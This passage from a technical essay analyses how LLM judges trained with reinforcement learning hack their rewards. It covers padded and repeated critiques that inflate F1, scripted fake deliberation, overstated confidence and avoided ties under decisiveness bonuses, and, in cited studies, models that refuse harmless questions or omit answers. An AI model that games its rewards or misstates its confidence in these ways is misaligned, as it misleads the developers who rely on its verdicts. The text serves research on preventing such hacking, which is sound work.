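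Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits each annotator's explanation into separate reasons, and the benchmark keeps pairs with three to seven reasons. The judge lists five reasons in order of importance. Another model then matches the two lists one to one and scores each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all pairs.

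In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the labelled winner. o3 recovers three of the four human reasons, including that the other answer never names the product and exceeds the limit. o3-mini recovers none of them, and instead credits the winner for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters.

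Even the best models score only about 0.4. A valid reason that the annotator left out scores zero, so this doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the models' reasons are wrong. Replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores (R² = 0.983), which shows that the matching is stable, but valid reasons that the annotator left out still score zero.

### What training on labels alone does to the reasons

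Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts. The judges' rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs. DeepSeek-R1 classified each reason, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent. Reasons such as "Response B is more detailed" replaced ones that pointed to a specific error.

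*R-Align* provides a second test. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges of two sizes with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. They rewarded one version for right verdicts, and the other only for right verdicts whose reasons also passed the check. They then used each judge to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. The first three columns of figures give spurious correctness in per cent, and the last gives the trained copy's average score on eight benchmarks. The average before training was 53.9.

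| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | Score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 | 61.7 |

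Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised its spurious correctness by seven to nine points on every benchmark, but its accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The smaller judge barely changed, and on HelpSteer3 it improved slightly. So rewarding verdicts doesn't always do damage, though it clearly did in Wang's experiments and at one of Lai's two judge sizes.

Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning that a judge predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training so that nobody corrects them. These experiments contain no evidence of hidden goals or intent to deceive. Vague critiques earned as much reward as careful ones, which is enough to explain why careful ones became rarer. "Spurious correctness" describes the same finding without suggesting a motive.

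### Paying for verdicts and reasons together

All three papers reward good reasons only when the verdict is right, but they combine the verdict and the reasons differently in the reward. In *R-Align*, the reward is 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the list of reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if the critique matches the human critique closely enough.

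That match uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's criticisms that match the human's) with recall (the share of the human's criticisms that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The critique earns the bonus if F1 exceeds 0.5. If the annotator made two criticisms and the judge makes three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique earns no bonus. With two matches, F1 is 0.8 and the critique earns the bonus.

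Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward on the rest. They also tried a simpler plan, giving the bonus on half of the data and rewarding only verdicts on the other half, but it did worse than rewarding only verdicts on all of the data. The researchers had to keep training MetaRM during the run, because when they froze it, it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

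On all seven benchmarks, the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge beat an otherwise identical judge trained on verdicts alone, averaging 63.4 per cent accuracy against 61.6. (The paper gives an overall figure of 64.8 for the better judge, which is higher than the mean of its seven scores.) The difference was larger when each judge had to pick the best of eight programs written by another model. A single program passed the tests 77.1 per cent of the time. The judge trained on verdicts alone picked a passing program 75.0 per cent of the time, and the judge also trained on reasons did so 86.0 per cent of the time.

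Wang and colleagues report larger gains in accuracy. Their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1 per cent on JudgeBench and 86.7 on RM-Bench, compared with 70.0 and 83.6 for a judge trained on verdicts alone. Their 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0 and 87.1, compared with 75.7 and 84.9. Rationale consistency rose to 0.372 on HelpSteer3. On creative writing it was 0.253, compared with 0.239 before training and 0.168 after training on verdicts alone. On this new material, rewarding human-like reasons mostly avoided the decline seen with verdict-only training and brought little improvement.

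None of these comparisons isolates the effect of removing lucky verdicts. A judge trained on reasons written by humans or models receives far more information about each pair than one trained on a single label, and that alone could make it better.

A model trained against a judge usually receives only the verdict, but the judge's reasons still matter because they indicate which verdicts it will give when the answers change. A judge that favors bullet points gives the same verdicts as a careful judge when the better answers have more bullet points. Once the model in training learns to add bullet points everywhere, their verdicts differ.

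In an example from Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B and a specialised judge, RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1 and 74.7 per cent), but their spurious correctness was 40.0 and 59.0 per cent. When each judge trained a copy of Qwen3-8B, the reward rose in both runs, but the copy trained by Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks while the one trained by RRM-32B collapsed. The comparison covers only two judges, which also differ in size and training, so it can't show that the reasons made the difference.

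The controlled comparison in the table also shows a modest benefit from training judges on reasons. Models trained with these judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than models trained with judges that learned from verdicts alone. Much of the gain came from tests of general chat. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model trained with the smaller *R-Align* judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9, while the model trained with the matching verdict-only judge scored 30.3. Wang and colleagues also found uneven gains with their own judges. Their method raised the score on creative writing from 62.0 to 69.1, but on hard prompts only from 19.1 to 21.2, with overlapping confidence intervals.

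### How judges exploit rewards for reasons

The first version of the bonus in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used recall. The judge began writing too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. For example, a judge that lists 20 criticisms and covers all three of the annotator's has a recall of 1, while one that lists four and matches two has a recall of 0.67. The long list has a precision of only 0.15, however, so its F1 score is 0.26, compared with 0.57 for the short list. With F1, only the short list earns the bonus.

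F1 worked for a while, but when the researchers trained for longer, with F1 and MetaRM together, the reward for critiques rose while the reward for verdicts fell. The judge's outputs became extremely long because it had started to repeat identical critiques. Repetition can raise F1 if the grader counts each copy as a match. Suppose the annotator made two criticisms and the judge makes two, one of which matches. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, and F1 just misses the threshold. If the judge writes the matching criticism five times, five of its six criticisms match, so precision rises to 0.83 and F1 to 0.63.

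The researchers changed the prompt so that the grader first checks whether the judge has repeated an argument. This closes that loophole, though the grader may still miss a repeated argument if the judge rewords it.

It may be surprising that accuracy could fall at all, given that a wrong verdict earns nothing. Let a be the share of right verdicts and m the share of those whose critique earns the bonus. The average reward is then

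a × (1 + λm).

With λ = 1, a judge with a = 0.75 and m = 0.40 gets an average reward of 1.05. If a trick raises m to 0.70 but lowers a to 0.70, the average rises to 1.19. The stricter rule in *R-Align*, under which the average is a × m, favors this trade even more, raising the average from 0.30 to 0.49. Requiring a correct verdict prevents a judge from being rewarded for a good critique when its verdict is wrong, but it doesn't stop the judge from giving up some accuracy for critiques that score better.

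Judges did worse in two experiments that rewarded their reasons without requiring a correct verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewarding critiques even when the verdict was wrong lowered average accuracy from 63.4 to 62.8 per cent, and late in training the critiques stopped improving or got worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, because the verdict no longer affected the reward.

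Wang's scoring rule gives no credit for repetition, because each human reason can match only one of the judge's. But the rule, which uses average precision, is weaker against long lists. At each matching reason, it calculates the share of the list so far that matches. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If the annotator gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Adding reasons to the end of the list can't lower this score and might raise it. Wang and colleagues applied the limit of five reasons when they measured rationale consistency, but not in training. Longer lists therefore can't explain the measured improvement, although the training reward still favours them.

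A judge could also choose the winner on other grounds and learn to write the explanation an annotator would give. Comparing its explanation with an annotator's can't rule this out. In *The Silent Judge*, source labels swayed the judges but their explanations never mentioned the labels, which shows that a plausible explanation may have little to do with the verdict.

### JudgePanel and staged discussion

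In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward reasons that contain a productive discussion. They first had several large models evaluate pairs of answers, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate about 8,500 of these discussions, chosen because the verdict matched the label. This model writes the whole discussion itself, including three speakers and, if they can't agree, a final judge. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using four rewards.

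One reward is for correct formatting. The outcome reward gives 1 for a right verdict and partial credit for a wrong one if some of the speakers had the right answer. The discussion reward gives 1 when a speaker changes position and the verdict is right, or when all speakers agree at once and are right. The efficiency reward is higher when speakers agree early on the right answer, gives 0.8 when discussion corrects an initial mistake, and subtracts 0.3 when discussion overturns a correct majority.

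Qian and colleagues intend the discussion reward to favour genuine changes of position over cosmetic ones, but its formula depends only on whether some speaker's verdict changed and whether the final verdict was right. Because one model writes every speaker's lines, it can choose a verdict first and then script a disagreement. The table gives the sum of the outcome, discussion and efficiency rewards for three scripts that all end in the verdict the judge favours, assuming one of the two answers is better.

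| Script | If the verdict is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three speakers agree at once | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| One speaker dissents, then gives in | 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Two speakers start with the other answer, then switch | 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

If the judge assigns probability p to its verdict being correct, its expected reward is 3p for immediate agreement and 2.8p + 0.5(1 − p) for the staged reversal. The reversal has the higher expected reward when p is below about 0.71, because the judge still gets partial credit for a wrong verdict if it had a participant in the discussion give the other answer. The actual training normalises each reward separately and adjusts the weights as it goes, so the threshold would differ. The outcome reward starts with a weight of 5 and the discussion reward with a weight of 2, and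 extra weight on the outcome makes the partial credit more valuable.

There is no direct evidence that JudgePanel learned to fake deliberation. Its training discourages this, because the model first imitates real discussions and is then penalised for drifting away from that starting point. Qian and colleagues also looked for fake deliberation by examining cases where a speaker changed position. In those cases the final verdict was right 91.0 per cent of the time on RewardBench and 85.7 per cent on RM-Bench, which they compare with 50 per cent for random changes. The judge's overall accuracy, 91.3 and 87.5 per cent, is a more useful baseline. Verdicts that followed a change of position were about as accurate as the rest. Scripted changes would produce this result, but real discussion of harder pairs could too. Comparing the final verdict with the one the same judge reaches when it can't write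 a discussion would separate the two explanations.

Their other checks show that the speakers use different words from one another and that the discussion doesn't copy the opening statements, but not that an argument changed the verdict. Removing the discussion reward lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3 to 88.2 per cent, so the reward seems to help. But removing the formatting reward, which the judge learns to satisfy within about 50 steps, lowered accuracy by almost as much, to 89.0 per cent.

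A genuine discussion can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Qian and colleagues give an example from the original panel, which compared two programs for finding the fewest steps that reduce a number to zero. After k steps, the remainder must be a sum of k powers of two, so it can't be smaller than k. The first program omits this condition. Given the numbers 5 and 2, it returns 2, although the task is impossible. The panel rightly prefers the second program, but the dissenting speaker is persuaded mainly by the claim that the first program mishandles negative numbers, which it in fact excludes. A filter that keeps every discussion with a right verdict would keep this one, and a judge that imitates it learns spurious correctness before reinforcement learning begins.

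## Why can a bonus for decisiveness be exploited?

Some developers reward a judge for being decisive as well as right. The judge may earn a bonus for scoring two answers far apart, for stating high confidence, or for giving any verdict other than a tie or an abstention. It can earn this bonus without assessing the answers any better, because scoring them 10 and 1 takes no more skill than scoring them 8 and 7.

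### Why developers want decisive verdicts

A tie is little help to a developer who has to pick one of several answers. Ties also waste data when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards for another model, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if the judge rates all the answers equally good. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* prevents this by always ranking one answer above the other. When its developers mixed its verdicts with problems that a program graded as right or wrong, they discarded 35 to 49 per cent of the program-graded groups of answers because every answer in the group got the same grade. They discarded none of the groups graded by the judge.

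A model can also hack a reward by failing to commit to an answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored the answer. On 320 test questions, the share of outputs with a usable answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent, and accuracy across all questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent. Accuracy among usable answers rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent, but the model gave only about 35 of them after training. On a smaller test set, accuracy among usable answers fell from 54.2 to 20.0 per cent, with only five usable answers after training.

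Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room to answer. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, but outputs were capped at 256 tokens, and the answer had to come last. Outputs grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of 250 in the second half, so many probably reached the cap before the answer. Either way, leaving out the answer didn't reduce the model's reward.

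A reward can also directly favour the safe option. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model, used as the standard of correctness, classed 42.6 per cent of a 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, and 48.1 per cent when the training data were ambiguous. Refusing harmless questions was a main type of reward hacking. When the reward also compared the output with a reference answer, the figures fell to 25.5 and 30.6 per cent.

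These experiments trained models that answer questions, but a judge that is allowed to abstain can avoid penalties in the same way. If a wrong verdict lowers its reward and an abstention doesn't, the judge can abstain on every hard pair. A bonus for committing to a verdict is an obvious remedy, but the judge may then commit when it shouldn't or overstate its confidence.

### What the bonus does to stated confidence

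The calculations that follow are worked examples, not published results. As before, p is the judge's belief that its verdict is right, and c is the confidence it states. When a judge picks the better of two answers, p is at least 0.5. Since 2c − 1 is 0 when c is 0.5 and 1 when c is 1, a bonus of L(2c − 1) grows with stated confidence up to a maximum of L.

Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the judge gets the bonus in both cases. Its expected reward is

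p + L(2c − 1).

Raising the reported confidence c always raises the judge's average reward, whatever its belief p, so the judge does best to report certainty on every pair. With L = 0.2 and p = 0.6, an honest report earns 0.64 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.80.

A developer might try to prevent this by paying the bonus only when the verdict is right. The expected reward is then

p × (1 + L(2c − 1)),

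which still rises with c. At the same belief of 0.6, honesty earns 0.624 and certainty earns 0.72. The condition stops the judge from profiting when it is confidently wrong, but it doesn't make a confident mistake any worse than a hesitant one. Both earn 0, so the judge risks nothing by overstating its confidence.

Subtracting the bonus from wrong verdicts doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate either. The expected reward becomes p + L(2c − 1)(2p − 1), and since 2p − 1 is positive for any belief above 0.5, the judge still does best by reporting certainty. A judge that is 60 per cent sure gains the bonus six times for every four times it loses it. To deter exaggeration, the penalty for a wrong verdict has to grow faster with reported confidence than the bonus for a correct one.

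The Brier score has this property. Adding the bonus to the negative Brier score gives an expected reward of

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p) + L(2c − 1).

Its slope with respect to c is 2(p − c) + 2L, which is zero at c = p + L. The judge should therefore add L to its belief, up to a limit of 1. The table shows the result for L = 0.2.

| Belief | Best report | Gain in reward over honesty | Brier score if honest | Brier score of best report |
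|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Until the report reaches 1, the reward rises by L² and the Brier score worsens by the same amount. This meets the strict definition of reward hacking, since the measured reward rises while calibration gets worse. A small bonus does little harm here. With L = 0.05, a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.65, and the Brier score worsens by 0.0025. But under the rewards without a Brier term, even a tiny bonus makes certainty the best report.

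In all of these examples, the bonus distorts the judge's reported confidence but not its choice between the two answers, because the judge still earns the highest expected reward by choosing the one it estimates to be better. If the judge can also declare a tie or abstain, the bonus can distort its choice as well.

### Ties and abstention

Suppose the labels include ties, and the judge earns 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. It assigns probability 0.40 to the first answer being better, 0.35 to a tie, and 0.25 to the second answer being better. Choosing the first answer earns 0.40 on average and declaring a tie earns 0.35, so the judge chooses the first answer, even though by its own estimate this verdict has a 0.60 chance of being wrong. A reward for accuracy alone favors declaring a tie only when a tie is the most likely label.

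A bonus for decisiveness makes ties rarer still. If the judge gives a 0.35 probability that the first answer is better, 0.40 that the two are tied and 0.25 that the second is better, a tie is the best verdict. Adding 0.1 to the reward for any other verdict raises the expected reward for choosing the first answer to 0.45, above the 0.40 for a tie, so the judge chooses the first answer. If the judge gets the bonus only when it is right, choosing the first answer earns an expected 0.35 × 1.1 = 0.385, so the judge still chooses a tie. A bonus above 0.143 would make it choose the first answer in this case too.

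Giving a tie verdict half credit when one answer is better creates the opposite problem. With the beliefs 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a tie verdict would earn 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.675. It would always earn at least 0.5, so the judge would call a tie unless it was more than 50 per cent sure of a winner.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* tested its main model, which is not a judge, on BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions can't be answered from the text provided. Accuracy rose from 94.1 to 97.7 per cent when the text settled the answer, and fell from 92.3 to 88.7 per cent when it didn't. The developers attribute this to the model becoming more willing to commit to an answer. Its measured bias on the ambiguous questions also rose, from 4.33 to 7.39, so its extra answers leaned towards stereotypes.

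Abstaining differs from declaring a tie because it makes no claim about the answers. In the framework of Kalai and colleagues (2026), a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses w, and abstaining earns 0. If a verdict has probability p of being right, it earns p − w(1 − p) on average, so the judge should commit when p is above w/(1 + w). With w = 3, this threshold is 75 per cent.

Now add a bonus d for giving any verdict, right or wrong. The threshold becomes

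(w − d)/(1 + w).

With a penalty of w = 3 for a wrong verdict and a bonus of d = 0.4 for committing, the confidence threshold for committing falls from 0.75 to 0.65. A judge that is 70 per cent sure would lose 0.2 on average by committing if there were no bonus, but gains 0.2 with it. At d = 1 the threshold reaches 0.5, so a judge choosing between two answers never abstains.

Dropping the bonus and lowering the penalty from 3 to about 1.86 would give the same threshold of 0.65. So a bonus for committing has the same effect as a smaller penalty for mistakes. This is harmless if the developer wants the judge to commit at 65 per cent. But if the developer chose the penalty so that verdicts would be at least 75 per cent reliable, the bonus lowers that minimum to 65 per cent.

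### The bonus in JudgeLRM

The judge that Chen and colleagues trained, JudgeLRM, had a bonus of this kind. It scores each of two answers from 1 to 10, and the training data contain reference scores written by GPT-4. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, its reward has three parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Order | 2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as the reference, otherwise −1.5 |
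| Score matching | 1 if both scores are exact; 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2; otherwise 0 |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the order is right and the gap is at least as wide as the reference gap, otherwise 0 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the design promotes "accurate, confident scoring". The confidence bonus doesn't directly reward a wide gap in the wrong direction. But the judge loses 1.5 for getting the order wrong, however wide the gap. If order and confidence were the only parts of the reward, the judge would do best to report 10 and 1 whenever it judged the first answer better. No reference gap can be wider than 9, so these scores earn the 0.2 bonus every time the order is right.

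Score matching limits the distortion. Suppose the judge is sure that the first answer is better, but thinks the reference scores could be either 8 and 7 or 10 and 4. Leaving out the formatting reward, it earns:

| Judge's scores | If the reference is 8 and 7 | If the reference is 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2 |

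Let r be the probability that the reference is 10 and 4. The wide report earns 2.2 + r on average and the narrow one earns 3.2 − 1.2r, so the wide report is better when r exceeds 0.455. Without the confidence bonus, the threshold would be 0.5. The bonus therefore makes the judge exaggerate only when the two possibilities are almost equally likely.

This protection depends on how well the judge can predict the reference scores. Suppose it is certain to rank the two answers correctly, but its honest scores have only a 10 per cent chance of being close enough to the reference to earn the 0.6 and a 50 per cent chance of being far enough apart to earn the 0.2 bonus. Honest scores then earn an average of 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 on top of the reward for order, while reporting 10 and 1 earns 0.20 even if those scores are never close to the reference. If the chance of a close match rises to 20 per cent,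 honest scores earn 0.22, which is more than exaggerating earns. A judge is therefore most likely to exaggerate on pairs whose reference scores it cannot predict well.

The bonus has no direct bias against ties. When the reference scores are equal, the reference gap is zero, so a judge that correctly declares a tie always receives the 0.2 bonus.

Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs that humans had labelled, with and without the extra reward terms for score matching and confidence. Without them, F1, which here combines the precision and recall of the verdicts, fell from 75.05 to 70.36. They conclude that rewards for accuracy and confidence both matter, but they removed the two terms together, so the test can't show what either contributes.

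Much of the drop seems to come from ties, which make up about 10 per cent of the full test set. On a version of the test that excludes them, what appears to be the same comparison gives an accuracy of 83.47 with the extra terms and 82.44 without. Score matching is the likelier cause of the improvement on ties, because it teaches the judge when GPT-4 considered two answers equally good. The confidence bonus could have helped, done nothing or done slight harm. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the judge's gaps became wider than its beliefs justified.

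### A margin reward that drove scores to extremes

In an experiment that comes closer to a controlled test, Huang and colleagues had their judge score both answers and added a reward based on the gap between the scores. The judge learned to push its scores to extreme values such as 0 and 100. They tried several versions of the reward, but none prevented this.

The earlier arithmetic predicts the same outcome. If a judge gains the margin for a right verdict and loses it for a wrong one, its expected reward from the margin is (2p − 1) × margin, where p is how likely it thinks its verdict is to be right. Whenever p is above 0.5, the widest possible margin is best, so a judge that is 55 per cent sure should give the same scores as one that is 95 per cent sure.

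The printed formula has the opposite signs, so it rewards wide margins when the verdict is wrong. This is probably a misprint, because a judge that learned to maximise that reward would be wrong most of the time, whereas these judges were right on more than 80 per cent of pairs.

The table compares judges trained with and without the margin reward on the same preference data. The figures are accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

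| Base model and reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, with margin | 96.5 | 66.8 | 88.7 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, without | 93.9 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 77.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with margin | 96.1 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, without | 96.1 | 78.6 | 85.9 | 80.4 | 85.3 |

Both models did worse on average with the margin reward. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on hard chat fell by 7.5 and 6.3 points. Incentives alone don't explain the drop, because choosing the better answer is still the best policy under a margin reward. One possible explanation is that the margin took up so much of the training signal that the judge learned less about telling good answers from bad. Another is the output format, since the judges trained with the margin reward had to produce two scores and the others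 apparently didn't. The experiment also measured accuracy, not calibration, so the evidence for exaggeration is that scores went to the extremes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that fixing the problem would require preference data with absolute scores. In the published version, they instead had the judge rate how much better the winner was on a scale from 1 to 3, and rewarded it for coming close to a labelled strength. They kept the scale short because of the tendency towards extreme scores. Overstating the strength moves the judge away from the label as much as understating it does, so this reward isn't a decisiveness bonus. If the penalty is proportional to the distance from the label, the judge does best by reporting the median of the strengths it considers possible.

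A strength term tied to labels can still hurt performance if its weight is too large. A 32-billion-parameter judge scored 89.5 per cent on RewardBench without the term, 90.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2, and 74.8 per cent with a weight of 0.5. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored 85.3, 84.5 and 78.3 per cent in the same three settings. At a weight of 0.5, misjudging the strength by two steps would reduce the reward by 1, as much as getting the verdict wrong.

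The Indian-language judge has a different safeguard against scores that are too bold or too timid. Besides penalties for missing the labelled scores, its reward includes a term that compares the distribution of the judge's rankings over a whole batch with that of the labels. This discourages the judge from giving strong or weak preferences more often than they appear in the labels. At first, about 33 per cent of the judge's rankings would have had to move to another point on the scale to match the labelled distribution. Training with this term reduced that share to about 8 per cent without lowering accuracy. However, the term controls only how often the judge is decisive, so the judge could still be decisive on the wrong pairs.

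*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* also describes a model that pursued a simple bonus to its limit. When the developers trained another model against the judge, they gave a bonus to the output with the shortest reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores for the answers improved. The developers concluded that if a bonus rewards the extreme of something a model can easily control, the model will go to that extreme to collect it. They replaced the bonus with a penalty that applied only above a generous length limit. Developers could similarly penalise a judge for ties only when they exceed a set share of its verdicts, which would leave it no reason to eliminate them altogether.

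### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

In JudgeLRM, a correct ordering earns 3.5 more reward than a wrong one, while the confidence bonus adds only 0.2. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a small bonus can dominate the training signal when the verdicts agree.

The table shows this for groups of eight verdicts in which half of the right ones earn the bonus, and everything else is equal.

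| Right verdicts out of 8 | Difference in advantage between right and wrong | Difference in advantage between bonus and no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 2.31 | 0.13 |
| 8 | none are wrong | 2.00 |

The bonus has the most influence on pairs where all eight verdicts are right. The judge has nothing left to learn about the verdict on these pairs, and they become more common as the judge improves.

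Such groups can be very common. While training the Indian-language judge, its developers found that all samples chose the same side in 78 per cent of groups. They subtracted the mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that small differences in the calibration part of the reward wouldn't become large updates. For another model in the same project, they kept the division but never divided by less than 0.05. That minimum wouldn't affect a bonus like JudgeLRM's, because the standard deviation in the last row of the table is 0.1. With a bonus of 0.02, it would reduce the advantages from ±1 to ±0.2.

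Score matching can also restrain the bonus within a group. Suppose all eight verdicts are right, two get 0.6 for coming close to the reference scores, three get 0.2 for a wide gap, and three get neither. Their advantages are +1.61, −0.11 and −0.96, respectively. Training slightly discourages the wide gaps because the two close matches raise the group's average reward above that of the wide-gap verdicts. The bonus has its full effect only when no verdict comes close to the reference scores, or when all of them match equally well.

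Chen's team also tried a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, with a penalty for reaching the maximum length. F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34, although the overall share of verdicts that matched the labels stayed at 78.28 per cent. A single training run is weak evidence, but the result fits the view that even a small bonus can matter when it rewards an easily changed feature.

GRPO's normalisation can produce overconfidence even without a decisiveness bonus. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained language models to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes, and rewarded them with the log-likelihood of what happened, which is a proper scoring rule. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO were well calibrated. RLOO compares each sample with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, and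 the paper attributes GRPO's overconfidence to that division.

For example, suppose a judge is scored with the Brier score and believes its verdict has a 0.7 probability of being right. It gives the same verdict in two samples, stating a confidence of 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other. The 0.9 sample scores better by 0.08 if the verdict is right and worse by 0.32 if it is wrong. On average, the honest 0.7 sample scores better by 0.04.

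After normalisation, the better of two samples always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores were. The bolder report therefore gets +1 in 70 per cent of cases and −1 in 30 per cent, an average of +0.4. The division has removed the larger penalty for confident mistakes, so training now favours the exaggerated report. Log-likelihood gives the same result.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* tests predictions of uncertain outcomes, not verdicts on answers, though it mentions preference modelling as one such prediction task. A judge with a decisiveness bonus could face two problems at once, because the bonus rewards exaggeration and the normalisation weakens the penalty that would otherwise limit it.

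Dropping the division isn't always safer, because the division also shrinks large rewards. Yao and colleagues tested several algorithms with an extreme reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. If one of eight samples contains the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, whereas GRPO gives it only 2.65. For a bonus of 0.2 earned by half of the group, GRPO gives the larger advantages, ±1 compared with ±0.11 under RLOO.

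In experiments by Yao and colleagues, 48 to 53 per cent of outputs counted as reward hacking with GRPO, and 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO. They attribute GRPO's lower rate to this dilution of extreme rewards. That can't be the whole explanation, since DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps the division, reached 67.2 per cent with the smallest model and 45.5 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Still, the arithmetic suggests that dropping the division helps, especially with small bonuses. It doesn't change what the judge is rewarded for, so enough training could still lead to the same exaggerated reports.

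### Can later recalibration repair the exaggeration?

A developer might accept exaggerated confidence and correct it afterwards. The usual way is to collect labelled pairs that the judge hasn't trained on, measure how often its verdicts are right at each level of stated confidence, and replace the stated confidence with the measured accuracy. For example, if verdicts given with a confidence of 0.8 are right 60 per cent of the time, every 0.8 becomes 0.6.

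A developer can correct the inflated reports as long as different beliefs lead to different reports. Under the Brier reward with L = 0.2, a judge reports beliefs of 0.6 and 0.7 as 0.8 and 0.9, and subtracting 0.2 recovers them exactly. But it reports beliefs of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 all as 1, so no correction to the reported number can distinguish them. This loses information about the judge's most reliable verdicts, which are the ones a developer would most like to identify. Under a bonus with no Brier term, the best report is 1 at every belief, so the stated confidence contains no information.

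Suppose a judge believes its verdict has a 0.6 probability of being right on half of its pairs and 0.9 on the other half, but reports 1 on all of them. Its verdicts are right 75 per cent of the time, so recalibration changes every 1 to 0.75. The judge is then perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.1875, but honest reports would have given 0.165. This difference in scores understates the practical loss. With honest reports, a developer who needs verdicts that are at least 80 per cent reliable could keep the half reported at 0.9. With 0.75 on every pair, the developer has to keep all of them or none.

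A real judge may not go as far as the report that would earn the most reward. If it states 0.96 when its belief is 0.6 and 0.99 when its belief is 0.9, recalibration could still distinguish the two beliefs. Distinguishing them is harder when the judge gives scores in whole numbers, and impossible when it gives nearly every pair 0 and 100, as the margin reward in Huang and colleagues' experiment encouraged.

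The developer could also ignore the stated confidence, sample the judge many times and count how often it chooses each answer. This takes more computation, and it distinguishes between pairs only if the verdicts vary. For the Indian-language judge, every sample chose the same side in 78 per cent of groups, so the count would be unanimous for most pairs.

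## Can a calibration reward prevent this, or is it gamed too?

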